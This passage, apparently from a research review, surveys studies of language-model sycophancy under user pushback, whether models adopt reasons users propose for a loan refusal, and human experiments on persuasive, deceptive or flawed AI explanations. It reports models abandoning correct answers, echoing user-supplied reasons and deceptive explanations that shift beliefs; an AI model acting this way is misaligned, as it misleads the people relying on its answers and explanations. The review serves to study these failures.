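Early studies often used challenges that implied an answer was wrong without giving any evidence. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues responded to models' answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?", and performance fell in all ten models they tested, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Such challenges cannot show how models respond to arguments.

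In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models respond differently to a counterargument when it comes from a user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the conflicting answer was right. In one condition, the model received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from the user. In another, it saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one.

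Seven of the eight models switched answers more often after the follow-up message than in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4.1 switched away from 23.5% of its right answers after the follow-up and 13.4% in the side-by-side comparison. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 80.3% and 43.4%. The table shows averages across the eight models, including some shorter follow-ups.

| How the model received the other answer | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
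|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal follow-up with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The bare assertion in the last row changed more answers than a full argument did. Its casual tone may be only part of the reason, because the formal messages also included a request that the model consider its earlier analysis.

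The experiment also makes pushback look more useful than it usually is, since real users are not right every time the model is wrong. Even if they were, "The answer should be C" would raise accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy was below about 55%, and the side-by-side comparison would raise it only if initial accuracy was below about 64%.

*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compared eight styles of follow-up on six models from 2024, using questions the models had first answered correctly. The styles included an insult, a wrong suggestion, and appeals to expertise or majority opinion. Repeating one style over several rounds changed accuracy fairly little, but mixing all eight lowered it more, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Max. Claude had the highest initial accuracy, at 85%, but averaged 63.1% over the follow-ups. GPT-4o started at 78% and averaged 71.3%.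 GPT-4o's average fell to about 64% when a system message set up a friendly relationship with the user, which is a risk for a bank that wants a friendly assistant.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to test the effect of an argument without social pressure. They had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They then asked a model one of the questions in a new conversation and, if it answered correctly, showed it one of the arguments, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice.

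When the models were shown their own arguments without being told who wrote them, they gave up between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. When arguments came from other models, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in these rates, and which model wrote the argument explained only 12.0%. Longer arguments had no consistent effect. The average rate across models ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. A loan decision with no single correct answer may be closer to a moral dispute.

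Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average. This may matter in a long negotiation, because once a model concedes a point, the concession becomes part of its own earlier text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models also tended to stick to an earlier answer when they saw it as their own, but not when they were told another model had given it.

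Most challenges both disagree with the model and supply another answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, of which it first got 119 right and 81 wrong.

| Follow-up message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 |
| Disagrees, offers nothing else | 71 | 12 |
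| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Disagrees and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Disagrees and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |

(Most of the losses after a message with the right answer are scoring errors.)

Tran concludes that the model's answer changes because of the supplied answer, not the disagreement. This fits the corrections, but disagreement alone also made the model drop 71 of its 119 right answers. If explanations behave the same way, an applicant who says "That's not the reason" may get an arbitrary new reason, while one who says "It was the size of my loan" will probably be given that reason. Tran tested only short factual answers from open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

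### Good arguments and insistence

Users may give a model a good reason to change its answer, so a change is not necessarily sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested 55 conversations in which the user introduced valid new evidence partway through. A metric that counts changes of side flagged 25 of the conversations as failures, but the paper's own judge accepted the model's behaviour in 14 of those 25.

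*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) counts a change as unsupported yielding if the model abandons a right answer after pushback that contains no new information, and as rational updating if the model corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a change should be judged by the support available at the time, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can be true. They kept a false claim fixed and varied who made it. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

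Shapira and colleagues conclude from this study that models give the user's claim too much weight as evidence. Sycophancy is more commonly explained as approval-seeking that models learn from training on human ratings, but the user's claim had about the same effect when the models were told that only an independent grader would see the answer. Who made the claim still mattered somewhat, since an unsupported claim had more effect coming from the user than from a neutral third party.

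Researchers also need to know how often a model would change its answer without pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with the user's pushback deleted and subtracted the rate of change in that version. They tested frontier models on 240 moral judgments, measuring whether answers changed, not whether they were correct. For GPT-5 mini, an opposing opinion increased the rate of change by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that stated no opposing view increased it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13.1 points and the challenge 21.7. A model's ranking under one kind of pressure barely predicted its ranking under the other.

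The effects were largest where a model's answers already varied. The opposing opinion added 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5 overall, but 91.7 on the ten cases where its answers had been most evenly split. Borderline loan applicants could therefore see the largest swings.

Whether an argument is good also depends on whether the user disputes the decision or its explanation. The applicant can cite her brother's guarantee when she asks the bank to reconsider, but the guarantee is not evidence about what caused the refusal. To correct the explanation, she needs evidence of how the model behaves, such as the result of running it again with a smaller loan.

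### Changes in confidence

A model may keep both its answer and its reason but sound less sure of them. Researchers measure confidence in several ways, and one measure can rise while another falls. Li and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. This confidence fell after rude or challenging messages, roughly tracking accuracy.

Tran compared several measures of confidence on the same conversations. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the probability of its words rose by 0.14. The probability it assigned to its answer being true hardly changed. When the user disagreed and supplied the right answer, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 84.5%, but stated confidence fell by 0.15. Stated confidence did not fall consistently in other models, and in Phi-4 it rose. So if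 the loan model's stated confidence that income was the reason falls, the applicant has learned little about whether it was.

### Changes in the stated reason

No published experiment appears to directly test whether users can change a model's stated reason while its answer stays the same. Such an experiment would fix the answer, have a user propose a different reason, and count how often the model adopts it. The existing evidence comes from studies of related questions.

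Kim and Khashabi noticed in their conversation logs that when models gave in, they distorted or discarded their original reasoning to fit the user's rebuttal, and seldom apologised. But this observation is informal and covers only cases in which the answer changed along with the reasoning.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looked at such reasoning sentence by sentence in a small model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers identified 1,462 sentences that were important in leading the model to a user's wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 41% of them as false reasoning that sounded plausible and another 22% as treating the user's suggestion as a requirement for the answer. The model therefore often gave seemingly independent reasons for a conclusion it had taken from the user.

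Reasons can also stay the same when the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its two reasoning texts were still 96% as similar as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. The result suggests that many models' reasons and answers are only loosely connected, although similar wording can hide an important difference.

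Two other studies come close to the missing experiment. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), rewording a tool's description changed what models reported about their own state, even though the task stayed the same. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user calmly tells a model that it preferred the response it had rejected. In the missing experiment, the loan applicant would misstate the model's reason rather than its choice.

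This evidence makes it plausible that models adopt reasons that users propose, but gives no estimate of how often they do so.

### Testing both accounts with fresh runs

Suppose a language model refuses the applicant, who earns 45 and wants to borrow 60. Its explanation is that her income is too low. She insists that the real reason was the size of the loan, and the model agrees.

The bank can test both accounts by rerunning the original prompt with one figure changed at a time. It keeps the model and settings the same and starts each run in a new conversation, without the refusal, the explanations or her objection. The approval rates below are invented to show four patterns the bank might find after running each application 100 times.

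| Income | Loan | Income mattered | Loan size mattered | Each mattered | Only both together mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 60 | 60 | 85% | 10% | 60% | 11% |
| 45 | 30 | 9% | 84% | 62% | 9% |
| 60 | 30 | 88% | 86% | 95% | 83% |

If only income mattered, the first explanation was right and the model changed it because she insisted. If only loan size mattered, her correction was right, but the evidence for this is the new runs, not the model's agreement. If each mattered by itself, both explanations are incomplete. This could happen if the model compares the loan with the applicant's income. If neither earning 60 nor borrowing 30 would be enough by itself, either explanation would mislead her.

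If the rate stays near 8% in every row, the changes may have been too small or the model may have refused her for another reason. The bank could then try larger changes and vary other details, such as her postcode. In 100 runs, a difference between 8% and 10% could easily be chance, unlike one between 8% and 85%.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) applies a similar test to models that choose between candidates. When a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate is that their profile lacks some fact, the researchers add that fact and run the choice again. Adding the missing fact changed choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The bank could include a similar control by changing an irrelevant detail of her application, such as its reference number.

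Starting a new conversation does not make a model more accurate. In Tran's study, doing so corrected none of the 81 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice. That is an advantage for this test because the bank wants to reproduce what the model did, including its mistakes.

Researchers could also use fresh runs for the missing experiment on stated reasons, because they would know whether the reason a simulated user insisted on was true.

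### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to train models to resist users, but this can also make them reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured this on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. A simulated user hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models trained on examples in which a model resists the user accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The paper's own method, SMART, trains models to reason before deciding whether to change their answers, and models trained this way accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

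Newer models show the same trade-off. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a source described as reliable took the same position, Opus adopted it in only 27% of cases and Sonnet in 98%. In half of these cases, the position was the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, so Opus also missed many useful corrections. Warning models only about deferring to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

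Some tests can't detect whether a model rejects valid corrections. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own confidence scores from earlier in the conversation, which raised its average accuracy over the follow-ups from 71.3% to 74.8%. But they focused on answers that were right at the start, so a model that refused every correction would appear to succeed.

Giving a model more room to reason may reduce the trade-off between suppressing sycophancy and preserving self-correction. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy makes models less willing to correct themselves when they have to reply briefly. With longer replies, sycophancy and self-correction separate, and self-correction has the larger effect.

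Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting both answers for evaluation in a new session, which gave the largest gap between corrections and losses in their study. This is less useful when the dispute is about an explanation. A model that compares "income" with "loan size" can judge which reason sounds better, but without results from new runs, it has little evidence of which one affected the refusal.

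A model that never revises its explanations is also a problem, because its first explanation may be false. It would keep giving the applicant's low income as the reason even if only her loan size had mattered. *Self-CTRL* (2026) addresses this by training a model so that its descriptions of its behaviour match what it does in separate conversations. A bank could also keep the dispute from depending on whether the model agrees with the user, by having ordinary code carry out the fresh runs and show her the approval rates whenever she challenges a reason.

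## How explanations persuade whether or not they are faithful

The loan applicant and the system may settle on an explanation because the system changed its explanation to satisfy her or because she dropped her objections. An explanation that persuades her need not be faithful. Researchers can measure persuasion by keeping the system's advice the same, varying the explanation, and recording whether people follow the advice.

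### The same prediction in different words

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, did this with 320 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the participants predicted whether secondary school students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether people in US census data had a high income. Everyone saw the details of each case and GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also saw an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prompts for the three styles differed only in their final instruction, and the researchers kept only cases for which GPT-4o made the same prediction each time. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

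Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow GPT-4o more often and judge less accurately. People relied on GPT-4o more when it gave explanations, but only neutral explanations increased reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance declined with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

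People who followed GPT-4o more often did not become more accurate, even though it was right in roughly 70% of cases. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. Suppose explanations make people follow right predictions 3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often. If 70% of the predictions are right, people gain 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points from the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy does not change.

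In another exploratory analysis, about 30% of the people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation. This difference was in the same direction as the previous result but was not significant.

### Explanations that argue for a wrong answer

GPT-4o's explanations at least supported its own predictions. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that defended deliberately wrong verdicts. In the experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. One group saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the other also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts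 were wrong.

Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with a reason, increasing belief in false headlines and reducing belief in true ones. These deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest explanations did. This may be partly because of people's starting points. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move down by only 1 point after an honest explanation but up by 3 after a deceptive one. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, and neither did trusting AI less.

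Deceptive explanations were less convincing when they were logically invalid, meaning that the stated reason would not support the verdict even if it were true. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive healthcare, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI system called the headline true on the grounds that the organisation was planning a bus tour for a campaign with a different name, but such a tour would not show that the event had been announced.

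*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reports a study in which about 600 people judged trivia. The published version reports only the results for headlines. One of the trivia examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the researchers seem to have reversed the labels.

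*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested explanations manipulated to preserve trust in wrong answers. More than 200 participants reported trusting the wrong answers nearly as much as correct answers with ordinary explanations. Most said they based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI system. The misleading explanations worked best on harder tasks, in fact-based subjects such as medicine, and among people who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI. Trust fell when participants repeatedly caught misleading explanations, but it recovered after a run of honest ones.

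That comparison alone does not show how much the explanations contributed, because people may trust a wrong answer to a hard question even without an explanation. The experiment by Danry and colleagues is stronger evidence because one group saw the wrong verdicts without reasons.

### Explanations with no basis in the model

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that invented explanations made people follow an AI system, although they should have done so if any fluent explanation were enough. The study's 80 participants received the lyrics and a short clip of ten past entries in the Eurovision Song Contest and judged whether each song had come first or last. They then saw an AI system's predictions and could change their answers.

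The AI system did not exist, and the researchers chose its predictions so that half were right. For 40 of the participants, they added explanations that ChatGPT had written based on a random line of each song's lyrics. The researchers call these explanations "bogus" because the text sounded plausible but had nothing to do with how the predictions came about.

Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions. This difference could easily be due to chance. On average, people in both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Before seeing any explanations, the explanation group also got 70% of their first guesses right, compared with 63% for the other group, so they may have had better reasons to keep their answers. The study is evidence against assuming that bogus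 explanations always make people follow the AI, but it does not show that they make people more cautious.

Reported trust, by contrast, was higher with explanations. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, though only 31 people completed this questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. No participant pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, even though the system had supposedly used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

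Spillner and colleagues suspected that people had become attached to their first guesses. A later experiment, reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), makes this less likely. In it, 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the others first had to make their own. Deciding first raised people's odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction by about 58%.

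Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions. Average reported trust was higher with explanations than without them when people made their own decision before seeing the prediction (3.34 against 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 5), but lower when they saw the prediction immediately (3.09 against 3.25). One possible reason is that people who have already studied a case can recognise their own reasoning in the explanation.

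Participants' reported trust in the AI was also only weakly correlated (0.25) with how often they agreed with it. The trust scores that Fan and colleagues collected may therefore be a poor guide to whether people would act on a misleading explanation. A bank could likewise find that applicants trust its system more after an explanation, without learning whether the explanation changed what they do.

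### Flaws that readers notice and miss

Readers who cannot see inside a model can still look for flaws in its explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they find them. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a description of a moral situation, along with an AI model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors, then in some versions removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added a made-up detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

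| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people overlooked a missing step, even though the question had prompted them to look for errors. Some may have thought the step too obvious to state. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in the unedited reasoning of six models.

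This is a problem for negotiated explanations because a system can drop a disputed reason without making the rest of the explanation contradictory. If the bank's system removes the size of the loan from its reasons, the remaining text about income still reads well. The applicant knows that the system removed it at her request, but a bank employee who reads only the final version sees no sign that anything is missing.

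People who missed a flaw planted in the system's reasoning trusted the system almost as much as people shown reasoning without one (3.12 against 3.23), while those who reported an error trusted it much less (1.99). Missing the flaw may have preserved trust, but the people who missed it may also have read less carefully because they already agreed with the verdict.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in some versions and "definitely" in others. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages seem to include reasoning without a planted flaw, since the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. Some of the decline could therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which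 suggests that a confident tone also makes real flaws harder to notice.

Some contradictions occur without anyone deliberately adding them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

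| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement in both columns. Participants rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7, so the explanations did little to help them tell the two apart.

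Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, which is not true of every system. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers in 69.7% of cases when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, they agreed in about 73%. Self-contradictory explanations therefore did not make wrong answers more persuasive than they were with no explanation.

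Kim and colleagues did not control which explanations were inconsistent, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The explanation about Brazil also contained the figures readers needed to work out the right answer. Participants still accepted nearly 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them, which is more worrying. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight inconsistencies, but they did not test this.

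### Whether faithfulness made a difference

None of these experiments measured how faithful the explanations were. In two of them, the researchers made sure the explanations could not be faithful, but did not compare them with faithful ones.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Faithfulness to a model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues | Persuasive style | Possible, but untested |
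| Danry and colleagues | Truth and logic of the reasons | Not applicable, because the researchers chose the verdicts |
| Fan and colleagues | Misleading or ordinary explanations | Not measured |
| Spillner and colleagues (songs) | Bogus explanations or none | Absent by design |
| Spillner and colleagues (students) | Highlighted reasons or none | Absent by design |
| Park and colleagues | Flaws in the reasoning, and tone | Not measured |
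| Kim and colleagues | Explanations and sources | Not applicable, because the researchers chose the answers |

In the studies by Danry and Kim, the researchers told a language model which answer to defend, so its arguments did not describe a decision of its own. In the study of university students, the researchers also fixed the predictions in advance, then highlighted the three facts about each student that best matched the prediction.

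Readers often do not make Walton's distinction between an argument for an answer and an account of how the system reached it. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine interpreted at least some of its responses as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. A loan applicant without that knowledge could therefore read "Your loan is large for your income" as a record of the bank's calculation when a language model has only written a sensible argument for the refusal.

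A direct test would hold the decision fixed and vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. Using the bank's original formula, researchers could give different groups one of four explanations for the same refusal:

| | Easy to believe | Hard to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The size of your loan lowered your score | Your twelve years in the same job made no difference |
| Unfaithful | You have moved house too often | You applied on a Tuesday |

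They would then ask whether people accept the refusal and what they expect would happen if the applicant borrowed less. If people accept the refusal equally often after both easy-to-believe explanations, faithfulness adds nothing to persuasion. That seems likely, since people cannot see the formula. But the faithful explanation should still help them more in predicting the effect of a smaller loan, because only that explanation shows that the size of the loan matters.

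### What dialogue could add

In the experiments on persuasion, participants saw a fixed text for each case and could not reply to it. The results from Kim and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can discourage people from asking the questions that an interactive system depends on to reveal problems. For each answer, participants could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied. They wrote a question in 65.3% of cases when Theta gave only a wrong answer, but in 27.6% when it added an explanation.

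If the user does object, the system gets information about what she doubts and another chance to persuade her. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found language models are generally more persuasive over several messages than in one, and a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in conversation than a human. But another study they mention found that engaging more closely with a fixed text can be similarly effective, so some of the benefit may come from attention rather than the exchange. This research is mostly about attitudes and beliefs, such as views on vaccines, not explanations of a model's own decisions.

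*Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Lomo, Singh and Ray, 2026) proposes that interactive explanations make a system seem more human, which affects whether users think it is trying to help or persuade them, and in turn how much they rely on it. A humanlike system might win an applicant's trust or make her suspicious of its motives. The abstract describes an experiment in which 100 people try to detect deceptive hotel reviews, but it gives no results. An earlier proposal, *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance* (Lomo and Singh, 2025), predicted that dialogue would help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, also without results. Both ideas are plausible but remain hypotheses.

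A dialogue gives users more chances to find contradictions, because they can ask about the same decision in several ways, but it also lets the system remove a contradiction without checking the model. Suppose the bank's system tells the applicant that it refused her because of her income alone, and she replies that a colleague with the same salary and an equally clean credit history got a loan. The system could answer that the colleague borrowed 30 instead of 60, which is true and relevant under the formula. It could also answer that he has been in his job for longer, which may be true but made no difference to the decision. Either answer removes the contradiction. The applicant may find both equally convincing, and she could only tell which difference mattered if the formula were rerun.

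## What studies of people working with interactive explanations found

Other researchers have tested whether people are better at noticing an AI system's mistakes when they can question it or change its inputs while using its advice to make decisions. The participants usually play a loan officer rather than an applicant. The system recommends an answer and explains it, but the officer makes the final decision.

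### Measuring when people follow advice

If a loan officer would have approved a loan anyway, her agreement with the system does not show that she relied on it. Many experiments therefore have each participant decide alone, see the advice, and then decide again. This two-stage design lets researchers look at the cases where a participant's first decision differed from the advice. If there are only two possible answers, either the first decision or the advice must be right in those cases.

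Two measures summarise what she does in these cases:

relative AI reliance = times she switched to right advice / times she was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her right answer / times she was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose she judges ten loans with a system that gives the right advice on seven.

| Her first answer | The advice | Loans | Right in the end |
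|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 1 |

Her relative AI reliance is 2/3 and her relative self-reliance is 1/2. She starts with six right answers and ends with seven. She would also have got seven by copying the system every time, which would have given her a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. If she had always known whether to trust herself or the system, she would have got nine.

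The two figures together show whether she can tell good advice from bad. They add up to 1 for someone who gives way equally often to right and wrong advice. A total above 1, such as this officer's 1.17, means she gives way more often to right advice.

These measures ignore the five loans on which she and the system agreed from the start, but some other measures count them. The terms also vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that the same switch from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the scheme.

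### Five versions of a loan adviser

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used this design to test conversational explanations ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 details such as income, loan amount and credit history. In a pilot study, people got about 60% right without help. The researchers chose applications on which their model was right 70% of the time, so that its advice would be useful but risky to follow blindly.

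Everyone decided alone, saw the model's prediction and decided again. The five groups differed in what came with the prediction:

- no explanation
- a dashboard with SHAP scores, partial dependence plots, the smallest change that would flip the prediction, predictions for changed inputs, and a path through a decision tree
- a scripted chat that offered the same five explanations through buttons and menus
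- an "evaluative" chat, which also steered people towards the details they had based their first decision on
- a chat in which an agent built on GPT-4 chose the explanation method and wrote the reply

| Average | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
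| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four groups with explanations had significantly lower self-reliance than the group without them, meaning they more often gave up a right answer for wrong advice. The agent's users also had significantly lower self-reliance than the dashboard's users. The difference between the agent and the scripted chat was not significant, so the study does not show that using a language model in a chat increases overreliance.

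Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), although people with the agent spent almost three times as long as people without explanations. The officer's ten loans show how accuracy can barely change even when reliance does. If her reliance changed from the average without explanations to the average with the scripted chat, she would gain 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 right answers by accepting more good advice and lose 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 by accepting more bad advice. The gain from good advice is itself uncertain. Average AI reliance was higher in all four groups with explanations than in the group without, but the difference was significant only for the scripted chat, and the overall test for AI reliance (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

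In every group, the two reliance figures add up to less than 1, from 0.92 without explanations to 0.59 with the agent. Taken at face value, this means people gave way more readily when the advice was wrong. But each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, and some will have made the same mistakes as the model on all three, so they had no chance to give way to wrong advice. The averages may depend on how the researchers scored these people. The wrong recommendations were also hard to spot, because the model was highly confident in two of the three, and a faithful explanation of a confident mistake will show strong reasons for the wrong answer.

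According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the study's test of that hypothesis did not support it. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the system. He and colleagues also compared the three details that participants said had influenced their decisions with the model's own ranking by SHAP. The details named by the agent's users matched that ranking significantly worse than those named by the other three groups with explanations. The abstract's claim of higher trust is also weak. People with the dashboard or either of the button-based chats found the system more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the chats did no better than the dashboard.

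The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data, but added the agent later as a follow-up. The agent's users therefore seem to have joined separately, and they may have differed from the other participants in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The study's most striking figure, the self-reliance of 0.11, needs a preregistered replication.

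The study also did not measure the quality of the explanations. It used an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so the path through a single tree could at best approximate the model's decision. Nobody checked how closely the agent's replies followed the results of the methods it ran. The study shows what people did after reading these explanations, but not whether faithful ones would have protected them.

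### A human expert in the chat

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, found much clearer benefits from conversation. They asked 120 participants from a university to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same answers for the five test images, so participants could compare them only by their explanations. The explanations came from LIME or Grad-CAM, which lays a heatmap over the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier's answer.

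Participants made their choices, spent about 15 minutes either reading about an explanation or asking questions about it in a chat, and then chose again. The people in the chat believed they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert wrote the answers.

| Chose the best classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, with reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, with conversation | 82% | 92% |
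| Grad-CAM, with reading | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the LIME explanations barely helped people until they had talked to someone. Misunderstandings recorded in the chat logs may explain this. Several participants thought the heatmap recorded actual heat, and one asked how the system could measure an animal's temperature from a photograph. Others thought the classifier used the explanation method to make its decision. One participant raised the problem of faithfulness, asking how anyone could be sure that the classifier and the explanation method followed the same logic. An expert can correct misunderstandings as soon as they come up, without having to anticipate them as the author of a fixed text must.

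The experiment does not separate the effect of conversation from the effect of extra information. The expert could explain anything the participant asked about, but the readers had only the original material. A written guide that answered the most common questions might have helped nearly as much.

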